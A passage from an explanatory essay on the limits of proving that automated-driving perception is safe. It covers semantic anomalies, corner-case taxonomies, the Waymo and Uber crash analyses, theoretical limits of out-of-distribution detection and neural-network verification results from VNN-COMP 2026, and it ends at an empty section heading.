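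Whether a model reports a hazard can depend on its instructions as well as the input. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding. GPT-4o almost always reported the dangerous finding when asked for all significant findings, but did so in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The effect was similar but weaker in 36 written driving scenarios. The models could report the same hazards when asked openly, so these inputs were not unusual for them.

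A model's domain of competence is also different from the operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. The model may even miss a sign with adequate training data because of the settings its developers chose. Restricting where the car drives addresses only the first of these cases.

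### Four notions that are easy to confuse

Several different problems are easy to lump together under "the car saw something strange":

- out-of-distribution inputs (unfamiliar data)
- objects of unknown class, which fit none of the model's labels
- semantic anomalies (misleading context)
- dangerous perception errors, meaning wrong outputs that lead to hazardous behaviour by the car

An ordinary car in thick fog can be an out-of-distribution input even though it belongs to a known class, and the model may still classify it correctly.

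A bear on a suburban street may be an object of unknown class without being a semantic anomaly. The software doesn't have to identify the species or interpret subtle details of the setting to determine that it should avoid a large solid object that might move.

The stop sign on the billboard is the reverse case, because stop signs are well represented in a detector's training data. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) defines semantic anomalies as unusual combinations of observations that are individually in-distribution. Its motivating examples come from Tesla cars. Some braked for stop signs pictured on billboards, and others disengaged driver assistance because of switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck. In the truck case, the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The paper describes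 these detections as arguably correct, since the objects really were traffic lights.

A semantic anomaly doesn't always cause a dangerous perception error either. The system may correctly recognise the billboard, or it may misread the sign when the car is already stopped in traffic.

Dangerous errors can also occur when nothing about the input is unusual. For example, a detector can miss an ordinary pedestrian at noon on a familiar street. Guérin and colleagues call such failures in-distribution errors. A monitor that flags only unfamiliar images will miss them.

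Even a definite perception error may be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues describe a sign that a network has never seen and that requires drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign with the same requirement, the car behaves correctly. If the software labels the scooter rider a pedestrian and uses a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, it predicts 3 m of movement in two seconds, but at 20 km/h the rider covers about 11 m. This error could be harmless when the scooter is moving away from the car's path and dangerous when it is approaching a crossing.

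*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network may fail to distinguish an unknown object from those it was trained on. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks does not need to learn the features that set a dog apart from both, so it may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for dog images lay from those for the training images. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, largely because the network represented cats and dogs in much the same way.

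The term "semantic shift" can also be confusing. Li and colleagues follow a common machine learning usage in which it means the appearance of new classes, so work on it may have no bearing on the billboard.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to seven scenes. Several answers depend on the training data or the system's design, so they describe the typical case.

| Scene | Is the input unusual? | Is the object unknown? | Can a limit on position or speed express the danger? | Where does the failure lie? |
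|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at night | Yes, across the whole image | No | Yes: drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance | Perception |
| Unfamiliar animal | Yes, in one part of the image | Yes | Yes, if perception reports an obstacle | Perception |
| Stop sign on a billboard | Only as a combination | No | No | The sign's meaning, after a correct detection |
| Traffic light carried on a truck | Only as a combination | No | Yes for hitting the truck, no for obeying the light | The light's meaning, after a correct detection |
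| Pickup towed at an angle | Yes, in its arrangement and motion | No | Yes, if the predicted motion is right | Prediction |
| Flooded road | Usually | Not necessarily | Only if the system also estimates depth or marks the water as impassable | The decision, in Waymo's recall |
| Stopped school bus | No | No | Yes, once the system knows that the bus requires it to stop | Either |

The table lists the flooded road as a decision failure because, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the recalled cars could detect the standing water. Federal investigators have also examined reports of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*.

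A limit such as "never brake hard without an obstacle ahead" would not solve the billboard problem, because the car may need to brake firmly for a real stop sign on an empty road. The limit would have to apply only to the sign on the billboard, so the system would still have to tell the two signs apart.

The last column also depends on the perception module's specification. Reporting the billboard's stop sign becomes a perception error if the module is required to report only signs that apply to this car. Elhafsi and colleagues note that common driving datasets such as BDD100K don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore. Training on those labels doesn't require a network to learn the difference.

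### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared centre turn lane. The pickup was angled partly into the lane to the right, where the Waymo was travelling, and the front left of the Waymo hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

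Neither Waymo had passengers, and the collisions caused no injuries and only minor damage. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. The company had updated every affected car by 12 January 2024, about a month before it filed the recall.

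The recall report gives no details of the prediction model, but a simple one shows how this kind of error can arise. Vehicles normally travel roughly in the direction their bodies point. Suppose a pickup is moving along its lane at 10 m/s with its body turned 20 degrees from the lane. A model that assumes motion along the body predicts a sideways movement of 10 × sin 20° × 2 ≈ 6.8 m in two seconds, or nearly two lane widths. Depending on which way the pickup points, the software may predict that the lane is about to clear even though the pickup is staying in it.

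The car would have made this mistake even if perception had measured the pickup's position, angle and speed perfectly. A reachable set protects the car only if it allows the pickup to move sideways relative to its own body, but allowing this for every vehicle would make the car brake unnecessarily for many nearby vehicles.

Waymo described such an encounter as exceptionally rare, which is plausible. But the two collisions were not independent, because both cars ran the same faulty software and encountered the same pickup.

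### A taxonomy of corner cases

Developers often call unusual or difficult driving situations corner cases. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) sort them into five levels by expected difficulty of detection. The last column of the table below compares these levels with the concepts used so far.

| Level | Examples from the taxonomy | Closest match |
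|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, glare | Covariate shift |
| Domain | Heavy snow, a first trip to Britain | Covariate shift, sometimes concept shift |
| Object | A bear in the street | Unknown class |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road, a demonstration | Semantic anomaly, in part |
| Scenario | Someone steps out from behind a parked trailer | No single match |

The match is good at the pixel and object levels but weaker at the domain level. Snow changes how the road looks, but moving from a country that drives on the right to Britain also changes which side of the road the car should use.

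The scene level is more mixed. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces an extended version of the taxonomy that puts "people on a billboard" at this level. The fallen tree also belongs here because it is a known object in an unusual place. The car should treat the tree as an obstacle but should not treat the pictured people as pedestrians, so a scene's level alone doesn't determine how the planner should respond.

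The scenario level includes dangerous but familiar events, such as overtaking a cyclist. These are mostly problems of physical risk, and the safe sets and assumptions about hidden road users discussed earlier apply to them.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) presents the extended taxonomy, which covers radar and lidar as well as cameras and groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. The taxonomy also has a "method layer", which *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) explains as cases where a machine-learning model reaches its limits, for example because its training data were incomplete. This layer is close to the domain of competence, and it can't be a fixed catalogue of scenes because retraining the model changes what belongs in it.

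Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to building categories from examples that people find difficult. For instance, Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that some BMW and Daimler systems drive themselves only in traffic jams. They propose instead that an input x with label y is a corner case if P_D(x, y) ≈ 0, where P_D is the distribution of the training set. Fog is then a corner case for a model trained only in clear weather, until the developer adds enough foggy images to the training set.

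The data-based definition fixes the traffic-jam problem but handles the billboard less well. Schmidt and colleagues apply the term "semantic" corner case mainly to new kinds of object, and they acknowledge that a known object in an odd place may not be a corner case for a model that ignores location. If the only relevant training label is "person", a photograph of a person on a billboard can look familiar and carry a familiar label, so the definition may not flag it. The definition is therefore most useful when the labels already contain the distinction that matters for driving.

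The towed pickup is also hard to place in a taxonomy of images, because a detector could have labelled both vehicles correctly in every frame. Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, in *Space, Time, and Interaction*, propose a separate taxonomy for trajectory data, the records of movement that developers use to build prediction models. The software mispredicted the pickup's path, so the case fits more naturally there.

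## Why correct interpretation of a scene resists proof

Zheng and colleagues found no formal framework for interpreting complex scenes, which could simply mean that nobody has built one yet. There is also an argument that part of the gap is permanent. It has four premises:

1. Safe driving depends on what things mean as well as where they are.
2. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can define meaning in terms of pixels.
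3. A proof needs a defined set of inputs, and the open road doesn't supply one.
4. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar would make up for this, but no general detector of that kind is possible.

Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of the objections are partly right.

### Avoiding anything solid

Class-agnostic obstacle detection looks for occupied space instead of members of known classes, so a car can avoid some objects without identifying them. If several laser pulses return from a spot half a metre above the road, something is there, whether it is a sofa or a bear. Defining a safe set requires only positions and limits on movement, so this kind of detection suits the physical proofs well. It also weakens the first premise, because many cases that seem to require interpretation can be handled without it.

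A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, appears to support this objection. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph (20 m/s), it was then roughly 110 m away. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels that the software gave her and the movement it predicted:

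| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

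Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it initially treated the object as stationary. When the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, the software treated the object as travelling along the neighbouring lane. The discarded positions showed the object crossing the road, so a tracker that kept them and ignored the labels could probably have predicted the danger.

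The car had enough room to act on such a prediction. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, she was about 50 m away. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, she was little more than 20 m away.

The misreading was one of several causes. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show, and the NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture. The system was also designed not to perform emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

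Uber later changed the software so that its predictions used tracking history. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This claim is plausible, but it covers only one scene that the engineers already knew about.

A car that ignored labels altogether, however, would have to slow down for harmless objects such as postboxes. Suppose an unidentified object is standing 3 m from the car's path. If it is a person who can accelerate at 3 m/s², they could reach the path in √(2 × 3 / 3) ≈ 1.4 s. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 20 m in that time, but with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s² it needs about 31 m to stop. If the object is between 20 m and 31 m ahead, the car can neither get past in time nor stop short of it. The car would therefore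 have to slow down in advance unless its software could tell that the object was a postbox and not a person.

Uber's engineers faced a similar trade-off. When their software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The NTSB reports that Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

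Other dangers have little to do with solid shapes. A car can avoid hitting the post of a stop sign without obeying the sign. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete can be similar in size, but only the concrete justifies an emergency stop. Deep water may look like flat road. Class-agnostic detection greatly reduces the number of cases in which safety depends on meaning, but the first premise still holds for the rest.

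### A specification for meaning

Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe formal verification in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* as a procedure that takes a system S, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that S must satisfy when it operates in E, and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Φ is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, because the output must contain the same items as the input in the right order. They consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a network that mimics human perception.

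A camera image is an array of numbers, perhaps three for each of a million pixels. To specify stop signs, for example, Φ must pick out the arrays that show a valid one. Even "a red octagon containing the word STOP" takes some work to express in pixel values. That definition also excludes a valid sign half hidden behind a branch, and wrongly includes the billboard, a sign printed on a T-shirt and one lying in the back of a maintenance lorry. Engineers could add an exception for billboards, but "billboard" is no easier to define in pixels than "stop sign".

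Developers usually train perception systems on images that people have labelled. The labels give the right answers only for those images, but a proof must also cover unlabelled ones.

The properties engineers can state exactly are often about consistency, such as a rule that tiny changes to the pixels must not change the output. Researchers can prove this for bounded sets of images. But if the network mistakes a billboard in the original image for a valid sign, the proof establishes only that the network will make the same mistake on the slightly changed images.

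Another approach is to train a network to supply the missing definition. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) examines an Audi network that computes the next point for the car to steer towards. The researchers found the relevant input conditions hard to write as constraints, so they trained an extra component, attached near the network's output, to recognise whether an input has a given property. The proof can then cover every input that this component accepts, but only testing can show whether it accepts the right ones.

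Signs also present a problem that training cannot solve, because whether a stop sign is valid can depend on facts outside the image, such as who put it up. If a prankster plants a genuine-looking sign at a junction, the image is the same as it would be for an official sign, but the correct label is different. Any function of the image gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

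Human drivers have the same limitation, and nobody would blame them for stopping. A fair specification would therefore require reasonable behaviour given what the sensors can detect. That is easier to achieve than always being right, but "reasonable" is harder to define.

### Specifying the outcome instead

Engineers can leave perception out of the specification and state what the whole car must do. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an automatic emergency braking system:

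G [moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", x_AV is the position of the automated vehicle, x_env is the position of an object in its environment, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula doesn't refer to pixels, and it ignores perception errors that don't affect the distance.

Researchers have written traffic laws in a similar form. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews formal versions of German motorway rules, right-of-way rules at junctions and rules about traffic lights. Under one typical rule, a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the junction. When rules conflict, a "rulebook" can rank them, so that a car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle. Some researchers have used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify rules such as keeping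 a safe distance.

This settles how to state what the car should do, but not how to determine what terms such as "red light" and x_env refer to in a scene. In a simulator, these terms have exact values because a programmer put the objects there. The programmer can add a billboard, label it as a picture, and count a failure whenever the car stops for it. On a real street nobody has labeled the objects, so the rule about red lights takes effect only after perception has reported a red light that applies to the car.

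To prove something about the actual perception network, engineers also need a model of how scenes produce images. Seshia and colleagues write this as R(s) = x, where s describes the scene in meaningful terms, such as which road users are present, R is a "rendering" process, and x is the resulting image. A guarantee for every s covers only the images that R can produce. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose using for R the simulators on which developers often train their networks. A simulator makes the specification precise, but it contains a graffiti-covered sign only if somebody has modelled one.

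Exact models of rendering also take a lot of computation to analyse. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that models the surroundings as flat triangles and calculates what a simple camera would record from each position. The largest road scenes in its experiments had up to 800 triangle edges, far less detail than an ordinary street, and took about an hour to analyse.

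The approach works better when perception has to estimate a physical quantity. Mitra and colleagues consider it unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colours, but easy to require that the estimated distance to the lane centre be close to the true distance. Engineers can measure the true distance with instruments, whereas a person has to judge the right interpretation of a traffic light on the back of a truck.

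### Limiting where the car drives

A guarantee "for every case in X" also needs a definition of X, and engineers lack one for the images that real roads can produce. The set of all images a camera can produce is finite, but a million-pixel colour camera with 256 levels for each colour can produce 256^3,000,000 of them, and nearly all are random speckle that the car will never record.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the operational design domain (ODD) until a proof becomes possible. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure for doing this:

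1. Start with a large set of environmental conditions.
2. Use data from those conditions to build a bound on perception errors.
3. Check that the bound fits the data and is tight enough to prove that the vehicle is safe.
4. If it fails either check, shrink the set of conditions and try again, always keeping at least one condition in which the system works.

Researchers used this procedure to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for an automated aircraft landing system. Both are measured as numbers, so the procedure can narrow their ranges gradually. A condition such as "no misleading pictures" is much harder to handle this way.

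Sometimes the operator can control the site. The owner of a mine or a port could list every sign, ban billboards and keep visitors out. The city of Tempe made a small change of this kind after the Uber crash. A brick feature on the central reservation looked like a footpath, although there were signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks unsuitable for walking. This makes it safer to assume that pedestrians will not cross there, without any improvement in perception.

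On public roads an operator has much less control, so the car must recognise when it is leaving its ODD. Uber's software allowed automated driving to start only on a mapped route, but the operator was responsible for other limits, such as not driving in heavy rain or snow.

The crash happened inside the operational design domain (ODD), which included urban roads at night and speeds of up to 45 mph. Uber could have added a condition excluding scenes with pedestrians away from crosswalks, but a monitor based on the software's own labels would not have detected the violation, because the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

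Mitra and colleagues say a car must be able to monitor its operational design domain (ODD) while driving, but acknowledge that it can't measure every relevant variable accurately. One method they describe learns to predict from the measurable variables whether the car is still inside its ODD. A monitor built this way is also a learned component and has its own errors.

Sinha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robots in general. They call provable safety guarantees "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because engineers generally can't identify everything in the environment that affects a learned component.

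The methods based on safe sets have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues explain that reactive methods assume the car knows its current mode, such as "clear" or "blocked", or can infer it reliably. They give the example of treating a cut-in as definite once its estimated probability exceeds 0.95. Even if these estimates are perfectly calibrated, up to one in 20 of the accepted cut-ins will be false, and the proof will then apply to the wrong situation.

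### A detector for everything unfamiliar

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can learn. If a monitor could recognise every unfamiliar input, the car could slow down or stop at each alarm, and engineers would not have to list misleading scenes in advance.

In their setting, a developer has n labelled examples of familiar data and no examples of unfamiliar data. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a detector h, which either assigns an input to a familiar class or flags it as unfamiliar. On the road, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar. The detector's overall risk is:

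R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is its average error on familiar inputs, and R_out is its average error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as n grows, at a guaranteed rate, for every α and every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Their main negative result is that no algorithm can do this if the distributions can be anything at all. The problem is overlap. Suppose one number summarises each scene, with familiar scenes spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar scenes spread evenly from 1 to 3. Nothing distinguishes the two kinds between 1 and 2, so consider a detector that accepts that whole range and one that flags it:

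| Share of unfamiliar scenes (α) | Risk if the detector accepts the overlap | Risk if it flags the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

A detector should accept the overlap when unfamiliar scenes are rare and flag it when they are common. The training examples are all familiar, so they contain no information about α, the share of scenes that are unfamiliar. An algorithm that sees only these examples therefore can't produce the better detector in every case. Flagging only part of the overlap doesn't help, because that detector is worse than the best one both when α is 10% and when it is 90%.

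Leaving α unknown might seem unfair, so Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also studied a measure that doesn't depend on it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. This measure is the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half.

They found that detection is still not learnable in general. In the example above, the best ranking puts scenes between 0 and 1 ahead of those between 1 and 2, and scores 0.875. If the unfamiliar scenes are instead spread from −1 to 1, the best ranking reverses that order, although the training examples haven't changed. A ranking that scores 0.875 in the first case scores at most 0.625 in the second.

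For the billboard, the amount of overlap depends on what information the detector uses. A tight crop of the pictured stop sign may look exactly like a crop of a real one, but a wider image also shows the edges of the billboard, which could distinguish the two.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if a detector reduces each input to one score, and different inputs can have the same score, then other distributions of inputs produce exactly the same distribution of scores as familiar inputs do. The detector will flag inputs from these distributions no more often than familiar ones. For example, a detector that used only average brightness would miss any change that left average brightness the same.

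Collecting more road data is not enough to ensure correct alarms if nobody labels it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that adjust their alarm threshold using unlabelled data. It constructs two worlds in which these data look identical but the correct alarms differ. Any method without labels sets its threshold the same way in both, so it needs a further assumption to tell them apart.

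### When detection can be learned

Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even when they never overlap with familiar ones. This can happen when the set of possible inputs is infinite and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of models is, and a finite value normally makes ordinary supervised learning possible.

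Garov and Chaudhuri showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that the problem remains even with no restriction on the detectors. A finite set of examples always leaves gaps, and an algorithm can't determine whether the inputs in a gap are familiar or unfamiliar.

Garov and Chaudhuri also identified several conditions that make detection possible. The simplest is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become less common as more examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also possible without this gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and at least one of the two varies smoothly enough.

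Uniform learnability means that a developer planning a test programme can work out in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm will eventually collect enough examples, but no upper limit on their number holds for every case. A gap of τ guarantees only non-uniform learnability, unless the familiar region also has a limited size.

The number of examples required can also be impractically large. Suppose each of d features ranges from 0 to 1, and two inputs count as close if they differ by at most 0.1 in every feature. Covering all combinations takes 10^d cells, which is 100 for two features and 10 billion for ten. Real data probably occupy only a small part of this space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data may explain why detectors work better in practice than the pessimistic theorems imply.

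Fang and colleagues found that detection is also learnable with a suitable neural network if the set of possible inputs is finite and the distributions don't overlap. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are 256^3,000,000 possible images, so the result is of little practical help. Their theory is more encouraging for unfamiliar images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The billboard is a harder case because its picture is supposed to look like a real sign.

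Li and colleagues reject the idea that detection is fundamentally difficult and blame methods that rely on classifiers trained for a different purpose, but one of their experiments fits that idea quite well. Keeping only the features most useful for finding a particular set of unfamiliar images improved a detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, features chosen for one set made the detector worse at finding others, so a developer needs to know something about the unfamiliar images in advance to choose the right features.

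In practice, developers have some examples of strange scenes, so they know more than the theorems assume. These examples can help a detector recognise similar scenes, but they don't guarantee that it will recognise other kinds of strange scenes.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write proofs on a large scale, so these difficulties might seem temporary. Experts have traditionally needed years to formally verify software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

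Engineers have neither a specification for the meaning of a scene nor a bounded set of inputs. An AI system has both when it has to prove that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. "Memory error" has an exact definition in terms of which parts of memory a program may use, and the size limit defines the set of inputs.

Proofs that take less work to produce could still be very useful for automated driving. AI could plausibly verify the code that runs on the car, which nobody had done for Pek's prototype, and could also prove that a planner follows the formal traffic rules.

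A faster prover still needs a definition of a valid stop sign. AI could write the definition too, perhaps better than an engineer, but someone would have to check it against real streets. If the definition doesn't exclude pictures of stop signs on billboards, the proof can be correct and the car will still stop for one.

AI might also become so good at interpreting scenes that it almost never makes a dangerous mistake. That would matter more to passengers than a proof, but the evidence for it would come from testing.

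### Guarantees that are still possible

The argument rules out an unrestricted guarantee that a car will correctly interpret every scene on public roads, but its premises are not equally well supported. The limits on learning a detector are theorems, though they apply only in the settings the researchers defined. The claim that nobody can define a stop sign in pixels is a judgement based on how hard the task is, and a partial definition might still be useful.

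The argument still allows many conditional guarantees. For example, engineers could prove that a car will stop at every stop sign on a fixed route, provided that its map is complete, its position estimate is accurate to within a metre and its brakes work as modelled. They could also prove that it will avoid every stationary object above a certain size if its lidar always detects such objects from far enough away, or that a monitor will flag every unfamiliar input that lies more than τ from all the training examples. Engineers then need evidence that these conditions hold on the roads where the car will drive, and much of it has to come from measurements and tests.

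## What can be proved about a perception network

Nobody can specify the correct reading of every road scene, but engineers can prove narrower statements about the networks that process camera images. The most widely studied concerns small changes to a single image. For example, if a network labels a photograph as a 30 km/h sign, an engineer may want to know whether it will give the same label to every slightly altered version.

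### Local robustness

A network that keeps its label in this way is locally robust. Let x₀ be the original photograph, c its label, X a set of images around x₀, and f_j(x) the score that the network gives to label j for image x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if:

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every image x in X and every label j other than c

Researchers usually let X contain every image whose pixel values all lie within a small number ε of the original values. If ε is 1/255, each value in an ordinary digital image can go up one level, down one level or stay the same. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so X contains up to 3^3,072 digital images, which is too many to test one by one. A single proof can cover all of them.

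The set X can be defined exactly, unlike the set of all road scenes. But it contains only inputs close to one photograph, and the result doesn't apply to other photographs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verification tools rely on bound propagation. They start with a range for each input, work out the range of each unit in the first layer, and continue layer by layer until they have a range for the output. Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

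h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

y = h1 + h2

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. Suppose x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. The simplest method is interval arithmetic:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h1 is in [0, 0.4].
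2. x1 + x2 − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h2 is in [0.1, 0.5].
3. Adding the two ranges puts y in [0.1, 0.9].

The proof fails because 0.9 is more than 0.8. But h1 reaches 0.4 only when x2 is 0.2, and h2 reaches 0.5 only when x2 is 0.4, so adding the two maxima assumes that x2 has both values at once.

One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Neither ReLU receives a negative input here, so h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 − 0.5. When we add them, x2 cancels and y = 2x1 − 0.5. The true range of y is therefore [0.3, 0.7], and the limit of 0.8 holds.

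Another remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x2 is between 0.2 and 0.3, interval arithmetic puts both h1 and h2 in [0.1, 0.4]. If x2 is between 0.3 and 0.4, it puts h1 in [0, 0.3] and h2 in [0.2, 0.5]. In both cases y is at most 0.8, which completes the proof even though the bounds are still loose.

Larger networks are harder to verify because many of their ReLUs can receive both negative and positive inputs. Suppose the input z of one unit ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. The graph of its output bends at zero, so a verification tool encloses it between straight lines, the upper one being 0.5(z + 0.4). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.2. This slack builds up over many layers. Treating negative and positive z as separate cases removes the slack for one unit, but n such units can produce 2^n combinations of cases.

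Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it could also be used to solve a large family of difficult problems in polynomial time. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. Each network can produce a forbidden output exactly when its formula has a solution. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and four tools solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables.

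### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for tools that verify neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

Thirteen tools appear in the 2026 results. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with case splitting, won the main track with 2,344 out of 2,400 points. The next eleven tools were Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814), NeuralSAT (1,726), NNV (1,150), CORA (1,056), Bright (1,001), n2v (985), SuperSimple (665), ACT (650), nnenum (489) and SobolBox (451). Agate scored zero after a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

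α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. "Solved" includes properties that turned out to be false, so the table separates proofs from counterexamples. It gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight vision benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network and images | What may change | Proved | Counter-examples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, 30–64 pixels wide | Every pixel value, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 80% of 45 |
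| YOLO object detector | Cut-down version, 52 × 52 pixels | Every pixel value, within a bound | 66 | 0 | 92% of 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | Every pixel value, within a bound | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters, 64 × 64 pixels | Every pixel value, within a bound | 139 | 38 | 89% of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixels | Every pixel value, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 62% of 200 |
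| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 100% of 18 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million parameters, 32 × 56 pixels | Camera position or angle, for example by 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 99% of 100 |
| Distance to a car | 0.5–68 million parameters, 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels | Five numbers that control a generated image | 8 | 12 | 95% of 21 |

The traffic-sign benchmark is among the closest to driving. Tools solved some of its problems by finding counterexamples, but proved none of its properties. The benchmark's networks use only +1 and −1 as weights to save energy, so this result may have little bearing on ordinary sign classifiers.

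Parameter count poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, some of which let very few pixels change, but solved under two-thirds of the problems for two tiny transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this result deserves some caution. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a tool that wrongly answers "robust". ACT also received ten penalties for wrong answers elsewhere.

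Verification software has bugs of its own. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Comparison with networks in vehicles

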